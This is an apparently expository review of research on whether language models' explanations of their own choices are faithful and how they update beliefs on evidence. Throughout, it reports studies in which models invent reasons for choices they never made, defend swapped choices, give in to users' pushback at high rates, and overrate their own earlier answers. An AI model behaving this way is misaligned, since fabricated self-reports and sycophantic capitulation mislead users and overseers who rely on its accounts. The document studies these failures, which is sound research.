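A model that explains its mistakes well may not be good at avoiding them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager had written the most formal answer. After each attempt, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model what had led to its choices.

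DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. Without added context, it matched only 23% of the answers correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, and its average confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, and used the word in 18 of 96 explanations. The number of mistakes doesn't explain DeepSeek's self-criticism, because GPT-4o was about as inaccurate but used the word only twice in 114 explanations.

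Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a report of how the model decided. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because DeepSeek may well have relied on stereotypes, in which case its explanation was faithful and its judgement was still poor. Each attempt was also a separate session, so the model had no chance to apply what it had said. The accuracy figures are weak evidence about writing in general, because the study used only three texts, all chosen or written before anyone planned it. A direct test would be to rewrite the teenager's answer in a casual style without changing its content and see whether DeepSeek then assigns it to the 17-year-old.

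## Fabricated explanations and the tests that fix the true cause

When researchers change a model's input, they still have to infer why its answer changed. A stronger design compares the model's account with a fact they already know about its choice or internal state. They either set that fact themselves or read it from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

### Swapped choices

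The trick that Johansson and colleagues played with photographs also works with text. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies and pick the better reply in each pair, a task that AI companies use to collect training data. After half of the choices, a new page showed the selected reply on its own and asked the person to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected reply instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

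Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One of them compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one about the planet Venus. After the swap, this person praised the other explanation for its "specific and accurate information", although it wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet.

Not all of the other 91% were confabulations, although they were all labeled that way in the study's first round of coding. Two language models coded a justification as "detected" only if the participant explicitly mentioned that the reply shown was not the one they had selected, and coded everything else as "confabulated", including complaints about the reply's quality. A second round separated justifications based on the swapped-in reply from those based on the original and those too vague to trace. Only the first group clearly consists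 of invented reasons. Nine participants described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, though they had not objected to a single swap. Many choices may also have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

In the test for models, each of fifteen models chose between two replies and gave its reasons. The next message attributed the opposite choice to it ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. GPT-4o-mini classified the responses as detected, accepted or ambiguous. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false claims, but when it accepted one, it went from calling Response A "unhelpful and repetitive" to saying that it "directly addresses the user's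 request".

These rates aren't comparable with the human ones, because participants could no longer see what they had chosen, while each model's choice was still in the conversation and the model could catch the error by rereading. Wu also tried a version in which the models first gave only a label, with no reasons. Acceptance of the false claims rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1 (from 1.5% to 51.7%), but six models still caught nearly every one.

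A model that accepts the claim may also just be agreeing with the user. In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The thirteen models with usable data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Models that give in this often might well defend a choice they never made while still keeping track of the real one.

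### Secret choices

A model can also explain a choice it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models (Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B) a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

These answers did not reflect an earlier choice. A model's weights are fixed, so its internal state depends only on the tokens it has processed. Every run had the same tokens up to that question, and therefore the same state. If one run then answers 3 and another answers 7, the difference must have arisen when the program sampled the answer. If the shared state had favoured one option, the answers would have clustered on it.

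Shkolnikov asked models why they had chosen an answer already in the conversation, and their explanations matched whichever answer sampling had picked. Such an explanation can't account for why one run ended in 3 and another in 7, because nothing distinguished the two runs beforehand, though it might describe a general leaning, such as a preference for even numbers. The explanations had to begin "I chose index N because", so the experiment doesn't measure how often the models would have admitted that they hadn't chosen anything.

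In a control condition, the prompt stated that the model's secret choice was option 8. Both models then assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When asked for the value listed under the option instead of its number, they answered correctly in all 160 cases. When the prompt also gave a reason for the choice, they repeated it in their explanations. These models can evidently retain a secret choice and report it later if it is in their context.

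The control also casts doubt on an earlier result. Luo and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for its secret during a guessing game and interpreted its changing answers as a changing belief. Shkolnikov found similar changes when no secret had been chosen, and almost none when the prompt contained one. A chatbot that offers to think of an animal for Twenty Questions has probably not chosen one unless it has written it down, for instance in a chain of thought that stays in its context.

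### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes read the cause of an answer from the model's internal activity. The Anthropic researchers who found the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how it adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

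When a user asked how it got the answer, the model's explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method is taught in schools and gives the right answer, but it isn't what the researchers found inside the model. The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but the carrying was made up.

According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its own method of adding during training without anyone describing that method. This seems plausible, and people may do something similar when they explain their choices with reasons that merely sound right. But people who ask "How did you get that?" often want steps they can follow, and the schoolbook method is a good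 answer for them.

To check whether the table affected the model's predictions, the researchers used a list of academic references in which the model was predicting the year 1995, partly by adding a 6 and a 9. When they replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model uses the table.

### Injected concepts

Anthropic has also tested whether models can report a state that an experimenter creates inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey first recorded a model's activations in response to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words. The difference is a list of numbers, or vector, that roughly represents bread. If *h* is the model's activation at some layer, *v* is the concept's vector and *α*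 is the strength of the injection, the model continues its computation from

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. A model injected with the concept of bread, for example, tends to start talking about bread anyway, and might then infer the injection from its own words. A trial therefore counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

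Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. That figure comes from the layer and injection strength that worked best, so it somewhat overstates the model's typical performance. None of Anthropic's publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Injecting the same vectors did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

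Even when a model correctly reports an injected concept, the rest of its reply may be invented. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", but Lindsey points out that the experiment can verify only that the model detected an injection and named the right concept.

A related experiment produced an explanation much like the split-brain patient's account of the shovel. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if he had injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, the model often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to have checked its earlier internal state, which Lindsey had altered, and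 then invented a reason to match.

### Detecting an injection without recognising it

Later experiments tested separately whether a model notices an injection and whether it can identify the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. The ranges in the table show how the rates varied with the injection layer, excluding garbled and off-topic replies.

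| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detected | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Detected and correctly named | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, above all apples, whatever the concept was. If they could sense the concept, their wrong guesses should have been closer to it. Correct naming also fell sharply when the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began. This suggests that models often name the right concept because the injection makes them more likely to say that word, and not because they have recognised it. A model that reports an injected thought about apples can therefore be right that a thought was injected, even if it has confabulated what the thought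 was about.

The detections are not all genuine either. At many layers, Qwen said yes just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Even at a layer and strength that largely avoided this problem, injecting a concept made Qwen say yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections more often than this under the same settings, so a bias towards yes accounts for some of the detections but probably not all.

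Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up that Lindsey helped to supervise. They found that Gemma 3 27B has features that make it answer "No" by default, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline by default. An injected concept activates other features that suppress the "No" features. Naming the concept depends on largely separate machinery in later layers.

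Gemma gave no false alarms after it was trained as an assistant. Before that training, it claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one, so its correct claims were due to chance. In another model, OLMo, the change came from training on pairs of better and worse replies. Training on good replies alone did not produce it.

### What a correct report depends on

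Even a model that reliably detects injections might not be reporting on its internal state specifically. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that an injection makes the model's state unusual, so in the original test "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts.

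With only two possible answers, "injected thought" is arguably a reasonable description of such a prompt. But the models also failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart when they could choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no interference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting oddity in general. They do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell the two apart.

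Lindsey had himself suggested an anomaly detector as a possible mechanism, so much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues require a representation *about* another internal state. They note that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside the model exceeded a threshold, and would pass the test without monitoring anything in this sense. Lindsey lists a similar requirement and acknowledges that his experiments don't demonstrate it directly. A weaker standard, that the report depends on the fact it describes, is probably enough for judging whether a particular report is confabulated, and even the threshold rule would meet it.

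When researchers read a model's state instead of setting it, the model may be able to work out the right report from the question alone. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences labelled according to its own activations and then had to label new ones. It did well, which suggested that it had access to its internal states. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well as the model using only the representations of the input words, before any of the model's layers had processed them. When they based the labels on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common label.

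### One invented report doesn't settle the general question

A model that invents one report may still be able to report its states in other cases, and it may hold the relevant information but fail to state it. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials with an injection in which the models said they had detected nothing. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed the difference. Injection lowered this ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was no, so the increase wasn't just a general tendency to answer yes.

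Macar and colleagues raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% by removing a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, though false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate test, they trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations, which raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training, without increasing false alarms. Models can therefore report more than they do in the ordinary test.

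However, a model that succeeds at one kind of self-report may fail at another. Noticing an injected concept requires only some sign that the current state is unusual, while explaining how one added 36 and 59 requires a record of the steps. A model could easily have the first without the second. Similarly, in a single game, the secret-choice experiment found that the same models reported a choice in their context almost perfectly but made up reasons for a choice that had never existed. Success at noticing injected concepts is therefore weak evidence that a model can reliably explain how it reached an answer.

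### Tools that describe activations can confabulate too

Instead of asking a model about its state, researchers can train another system to describe its activations in words. A natural language autoencoder does this with two parts. The first writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If its reconstruction is *ĥ*(*z*), with both activations scaled to length 1, the first part's reward is

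*r* = −‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

A closer reconstruction gets a higher reward, so the descriptions should come to contain information about the activation, but the formula does not require them to be true.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems that Anthropic had released. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the text the described model had been processing. They also tested whether the descriptions were informative by having a judge use them to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates.

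| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of description they take up | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

So a description can be very informative even if most of its claims lack support. One text gives the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell and his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but "Gellell" and "Ellzell" look a little like "Grizzell", so they may have helped the second part reconstruct the activation.

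The judge compared the claims with the source text, not with the models' computation, so the figures in the table don't measure how often the models made false statements about their states. An activation may represent something that the text doesn't contain, such as a guess about what comes next, and the judge would count an accurate description of that guess as unsupported. This probably doesn't explain the three incompatible names for one man, but it could explain some of the other claims.

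Lek and colleagues also trained their own versions for three models and followed them during training. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful, but unsupported claims and writing faults became more common. The correlation between reconstruction and an index averaging these two problems was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus (a Swiss open model) and 0.96 for Gemma. This alone doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated.

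Changing the reward weakened the link. The researchers noticed that the original formula gives no credit for some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description narrows it down to east or west. Both sets of directions average to zero, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the description gets no reward. The researchers' alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help the second part remove it. If the noisy activation could plausibly be either north or east, the same description now helps by ruling out north.

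With this reward, the share of claims unsupported or contradicted by the text was 72% for Qwen, 61% for Gemma and 73% for Apertus, compared with 84%, 78% and 81% for the researchers' versions using the original reward. The descriptions remained about as useful on average. It is less clear why invention fell, since the new reward doesn't check whether claims are true either.

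## What it means for a model to protect a prior

Early split-brain researchers suspected that people invent explanations to relieve the discomfort they feel when something doesn't fit. If language models do anything similar, we would expect them to keep their answers longer than they should. Testing this requires a standard for how long a model should keep an answer.

A *prior* is the answer or degree of confidence a model has before it sees a given piece of evidence. Here, a model is called "prior-protective" if it keeps its prior, or returns to it, more than the evidence warrants. For example, it might repeat an outdated answer after reading a reliable correction, or accept the correction but go back to the old answer a few messages later. The term is not an established one, and it describes only behaviour, without implying that the model is trying to protect anything.

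A model is sometimes right to keep its answer. If a user insists without evidence that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the model should keep saying Canberra. A model may also keep its answer because it overlooked the evidence, for instance when a correction is deep inside a long document. To rule this out, an experimenter can check that the same evidence changes the answer when the model has no strong prior.

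The opposite fault is deferring to whoever spoke last, as most of the models in Wu's experiment did when a user preferred the other reply. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports an extreme case in which models correctly rejected invalid answers to a set of logic problems when asked to check them, but then adopted 93% to 100% of those same answers when solving the problems.

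### Bayes' rule as the standard

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. In odds form, it is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if an answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two possible answers, which is odds of 4 to 1. It then reads evidence that is nine times as probable if that answer is wrong as if it is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1/9. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 4 to 9, so the model's confidence should fall to 4/13, or about 31%, and it should switch to the other answer.

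A weight *α* on the evidence describes a reasoner that responds too little or too much:

odds after = odds before × (likelihood ratio)^*α*

When *α* is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and when *α* is 0, the evidence has no effect. When *α* is 0.5, evidence of 9 to 1 counts as only 3 to 1, because 3 is the square root of 9. The odds become 4 to 3 in favor of the old answer, a confidence of 0.57, so the model keeps an answer that it would have dropped under Bayes' rule.

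A model could also reach 0.57 by discounting only the evidence that contradicts its prior, or by giving that prior too much weight. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes Grether's model, a common one in economics, which represents the weight on the prior by raising the prior odds to a separate power. The table shows a model's confidence in an answer after it sees evidence of 9 to 1.

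| | Starts at 0.8, evidence against | Starts at 0.8, evidence in favour | Starts at 0.5, evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| All evidence at weight 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Only contradicting evidence at weight 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Prior at weight 1.8 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Prior at weight 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.10 |

A single test with contrary evidence can't distinguish the three rows that give 0.57. Halving the weight of all evidence makes a model update too little in either direction, so it also ends up less confident than it should be when the evidence supports its prior. People often update this way. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants changed their views of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. The next two rows favour the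 prior specifically, which is closer to what people usually mean by protecting a belief. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) applies a similar distinction to human data, with one parameter that weights all evidence and another that reduces the weight of only the evidence that contradicts a belief.

The last row is the opposite error, and Kawada and Kellis found it in all nine models for which they report this measurement on arithmetic. In their example, a model is asked for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. They compared the probability the model gave each answer before and after such a report. The weight on the prior was between 0.20 and 0.65, where Bayes' rule requires 1, and it was higher when a user proposed the answer than when a tool did. Some of this underweighting might be reasonable. If faulty calculators tend to make the same mistakes as the model, a report of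 an answer the model already gave a high probability is weaker evidence, because a faulty calculator would often produce it too.

The correct likelihood ratio is harder to determine outside such controlled tasks. Suppose three news articles each provide evidence of 9 to 1 against the model's answer. If they are independent, the combined evidence is 729 to 1, and the model's confidence should fall from 80% to about 0.5%. If all three copied one press release, it should fall only to 31%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) therefore allows *α* to be set below 1 when pieces of evidence depend on each other. An experimenter who overlooks this dependence could conclude that a model is protecting its prior when it has updated correctly.

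Researchers can also hold the evidence fixed and change the prior. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) does this with hospital patients, changing only the risk estimate from the previous assessment. This isolates the influence of the earlier estimate, but how much influence is reasonable depends on how much information that estimate contains.

### Changes of mind that someone could predict

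Another test is whether a model's starting view alone predicts which way it will change its mind. For a rational reasoner it shouldn't, because a forecaster who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Testing for it doesn't require knowing how strong the evidence is.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use it to measure *belief entrenchment*, a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing view regardless of the evidence. If *b* is the probability a model starts with and Δ*b* is how much it changes, they fit a straight line across many questions:

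Δ*b* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*b* + *ε*

The slope *β*₁ is the Martingale Score, and *ε* is the residual. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. For example, if the score is 0.1 and beliefs of 0.5 don't change on average, beliefs of 0.8 rise to an average of 0.83 and beliefs of 0.2 fall to 0.17.

The experiment tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three tasks. The models forecast real events, weighed opinions from ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views), and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instruction, told to question their existing view, or told to argue only for it. A judge, usually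 GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability at each step.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instruction had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Telling the models to question their views made little difference to the average over all tasks and both kinds of reasoning, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. Debate helped with forecasting, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. All three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning came from paper reviews with the instruction to argue only for the existing view, although that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment.

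In forecasting, the setups with scores further from zero tended to be less accurate. This is only a correlation, and He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper reviews.

A model can get a positive Martingale Score by giving evidence too little weight. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure, and it sees evidence that points the right way 90% of the time. If it gives this evidence half the weight it should, its confidence rises to 92% when the evidence supports its belief, which happens 74% of the time, and falls to 57% otherwise. Its average confidence afterward is 83%, so the rise is predictable. Beliefs that start at 20% predictably fall by the same amount. A mix of these two kinds of belief gives a score of about 0.11, close to the average on ChangeMyView.

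But a model that gives evidence no weight never changes its beliefs, so it scores 0, the same as a perfect reasoner. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) calls the martingale property necessary for Bayesian learning, and this case shows why it isn't sufficient.

A positive score can also come from a first guess that was too cautious. If the answers a model initially rates at 70% turn out to be right 80% of the time, further reasoning should raise its confidence. This might explain some of the results, since reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. However, the score's link with worse forecasts counts against this explanation.

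The judge, GPT-4o, is another weak point because it is told to give its own probability as an independent observer after each step, so the score may partly measure how well the reasoning persuades it. The models also received no new outside evidence while they reasoned, so the study is stronger evidence that reasoning reinforces a model's initial judgment than that models resist facts against it.

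### The drift reverses when new data arrive

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated the same score for models that did receive new evidence. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemistry and biology experiments in ten rounds and saw the results after each round. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs about the best options from their reasoning and, separately, from the experiments they chose.

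They also found a flaw in the original score. If a judge happens to overestimate a model's belief in one round, the next estimate will probably be lower, even if the belief itself hasn't changed. This makes the model appear to retreat from its prior. For a perfectly rational reasoner whose beliefs have variance Var(*b*), measurement noise with variance *σ*² gives an expected score of

−*σ*² / (Var(*b*) + *σ*²)

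when it should be 0. Akke and colleagues corrected for this with the belief from the round before, whose measurement error should be unrelated to the errors in the next two rounds. In a simulation of a rational reasoner, the uncorrected score was −0.035 and the corrected one was 0.002, which was not significantly different from zero.

Even after the correction, the scores were negative, so the models over-reacted to new data instead of entrenching. This was true both with full chemical descriptions and when the researchers disguised the task with labels such as car brands and birds. The models' beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds. The models mostly stayed close to options they had already tried, which makes it less likely that deliberate exploration was mistaken for a change of mind.

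This doesn't contradict the earlier findings. Noise of this kind lowers the score, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. A model might well hold too firmly to its initial belief when it has only its own reasoning to go on, and then revise that belief too much when given data.

### The same answer, held more or less firmly

A model can hold two beliefs with equal confidence but revise one more easily than the other. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 might both put the chance of heads at 50%. After one more head, the first person's estimate should rise to 60% and the second's only to about 51%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the current prediction a belief's *content* and uses *weight* for the number of new observations the belief is worth.

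In one experiment, nine open models received the results of 64 coin tosses, either written out in order or summarised as counts. The models then received 16 new tosses, and the experiment measured how far their estimates moved. The first 64 tosses should have a weight of 64 in either form. Their weight was between 20 and 53 when written out and between 9 and 151 when summarised, and larger models came no closer to 64. Most of the comparisons were between two states of the same model. In five of six models, the written-out tosses and the summary could lead to almost the same estimate, but the new tosses then moved one estimate 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other.

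The two extreme weights, 9 and 151, came from different Qwen models answering the same question about a summary. Suppose both models read a summary with 75% heads, estimate the chance of heads at 75%, and then see 16 tosses with 25% heads. Their estimates should fall to about 65%. The model with a weight of 151 protects its prior, lowering its estimate only to 70%. The model with a weight of 9 abandons its prior and drops to 43%, even though both models gave the same estimate before the tosses.

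Li and colleagues argue that these models estimate how much evidence supports an answer from the text each time, instead of keeping track of it. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses. The weight was then between 58 and 67 in either form. Some apparent resistance to new evidence may therefore be a failure to count.

The wording of the question matters too. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B that a source had put the chance of heads at a certain figure. When they asked how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads, 16 new tosses did not shift its answer. When they asked for the chance that the next toss would be heads, the source's figure carried only as much weight as 54 observations. A test that asks only one of these questions could therefore make the same belief look fixed or open to revision, depending on which one it asks.

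Firmness can also change within one interaction. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B updated by about the right amount early in a series of repeated games and by too little later.

Comparing how far evidence moves different models is not enough to show which of them is protecting a prior. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), 16 pieces of evidence moved one Qwen3 model about three times as far towards the truth as they moved Claude Opus 5. Opus may have resisted the evidence, or Qwen3 may have over-reacted to it.

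### Does a model have a prior at all?

All these tests treat a model's outputs as signs of what it believes. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that outputs need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that writes "the year was 1998" has not asserted anything, and it is hard to see what the model could be protecting. But they accept that people can still acquire true beliefs from these outputs. An answer that fails to change when it should will mislead people who rely on it, whether or not the model believes it.

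*BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying how models defer to users, avoids the dispute by defining a belief as the probability a model gives when asked, without assuming anything about what is inside the model. This is enough to define prior-protective behaviour, but it does not establish whether the stated probability is related to what the model does.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this connection. They started from the view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs predicts its actions well enough. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. They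 then inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

For the strongest models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is good evidence that "belief" usefully describes strong models' behaviour, at least for yes-or-no questions. Smolin and Wilder concede, however, that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

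In the best models, a stated probability was also a good measure of the inferred belief, with over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. It was a much poorer measure in weak models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) adds that probabilities from separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Stronger models were mostly consistent within a single conversation. Inconsistent numbers don't prove that a model has no belief, because a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fully obey the rules of probability, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out.

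It can also be unclear which prior a model is supposed to protect. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each chain of thought. About half of the variation in those probabilities came from differences between the chains of thought. If an experimenter measures the prior in one conversation and the response to evidence in another, some of the difference may come from a change in the model's reasoning rather than from the evidence.

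### When favouring a prior might pay

In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) argue that favouring one's prior can be an efficient policy. They consider a reader choosing which newspaper to consult about future energy prices. Using a form of probability theory borrowed from quantum mechanics, they show that an undecided reader is least likely to settle on the wrong hypothesis if they consult a neutral source. As the reader becomes more confident in one hypothesis, the best source moves closer to that hypothesis. Choosing sources this way also requires very little memory, and the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of observations.

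This argument is about which evidence to seek. The reasoner gives full weight to any evidence it receives, and in simple cases it updates by Bayes' rule. The argument therefore doesn't justify discounting contrary evidence that a model has already read. It also relies on sources whose results have no joint probability distribution, which may not be true of newspapers.

*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) treats changing a belief as carrying a penalty of its own, with a parameter for how conservative the reasoner is. A model halfway through writing a large program may be right to keep its design after learning that another would have been slightly better, because switching would mean redoing work. But it can still report accurately how likely the other design is to be better. And when someone only wants to know the year of a battle, the model has no half-finished work to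 lose by changing its answer.

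## Whether models hold on to their own earlier answers

Each time a model writes a new answer in a chat, its input includes its earlier answers. Experimenters can therefore test whether an earlier answer has too much influence by deleting it from the conversation and seeing what changes. They can't do this with people, who remember what they have just said.

### Advice with the first answer shown or hidden

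In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran this test with questions about the latitude of cities. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It first chose between two latitudes. A second message then gave it another language model's answer and stated accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%, and asked for a final answer. The researchers invented this adviser and made it agree, disagree or give no answer. They either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions under every combination.

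The table shows how often the model changed its answer, and how far its final confidence in its first answer was above or below the level given by Bayes' rule.

| Advice | Switched, first answer hidden | Switched, first answer shown | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |

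When Gemma received no advice and couldn't see its first answer, its confidence was almost exactly right, and it switched answers only occasionally, partly because sampling is random. When it could see its first answer, its confidence was 0.21 too high and it never switched, although it had learned nothing new about the city. Psychologists call this tendency in people *choice-supportive bias*. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched less than half as often if it could see its first answer.

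An earlier answer can deserve extra weight if it sums up work, such as a long calculation, that is no longer in the model's context. But Gemma had answered these questions without writing out any reasoning, so the extra confidence was unjustified.

### It has to be the model's own answer

The model may just be copying whatever answer it sees. To check, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it must have been reading the question again. Averaged over all kinds of advice, it still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, so copying may play some part.

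Another possibility is that text in the prompt outweighs facts stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the facts and the first answer were both in the text. The bias was about as large as before.

The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then switched about as often with the answer shown (33.2%) as with it hidden (31.3%).

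A similar effect appears when researchers ask models only how confident they are in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's. Six open models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was in their own turn, depending on how the researchers asked. The researchers tested all four options of each multiple-choice question, so the effect extends to wrong answers that the models might never have chosen. Confidence also matched accuracy better when the answer was in the user's turn, which suggests that the models overrate their own answers more than they underrate other people's.

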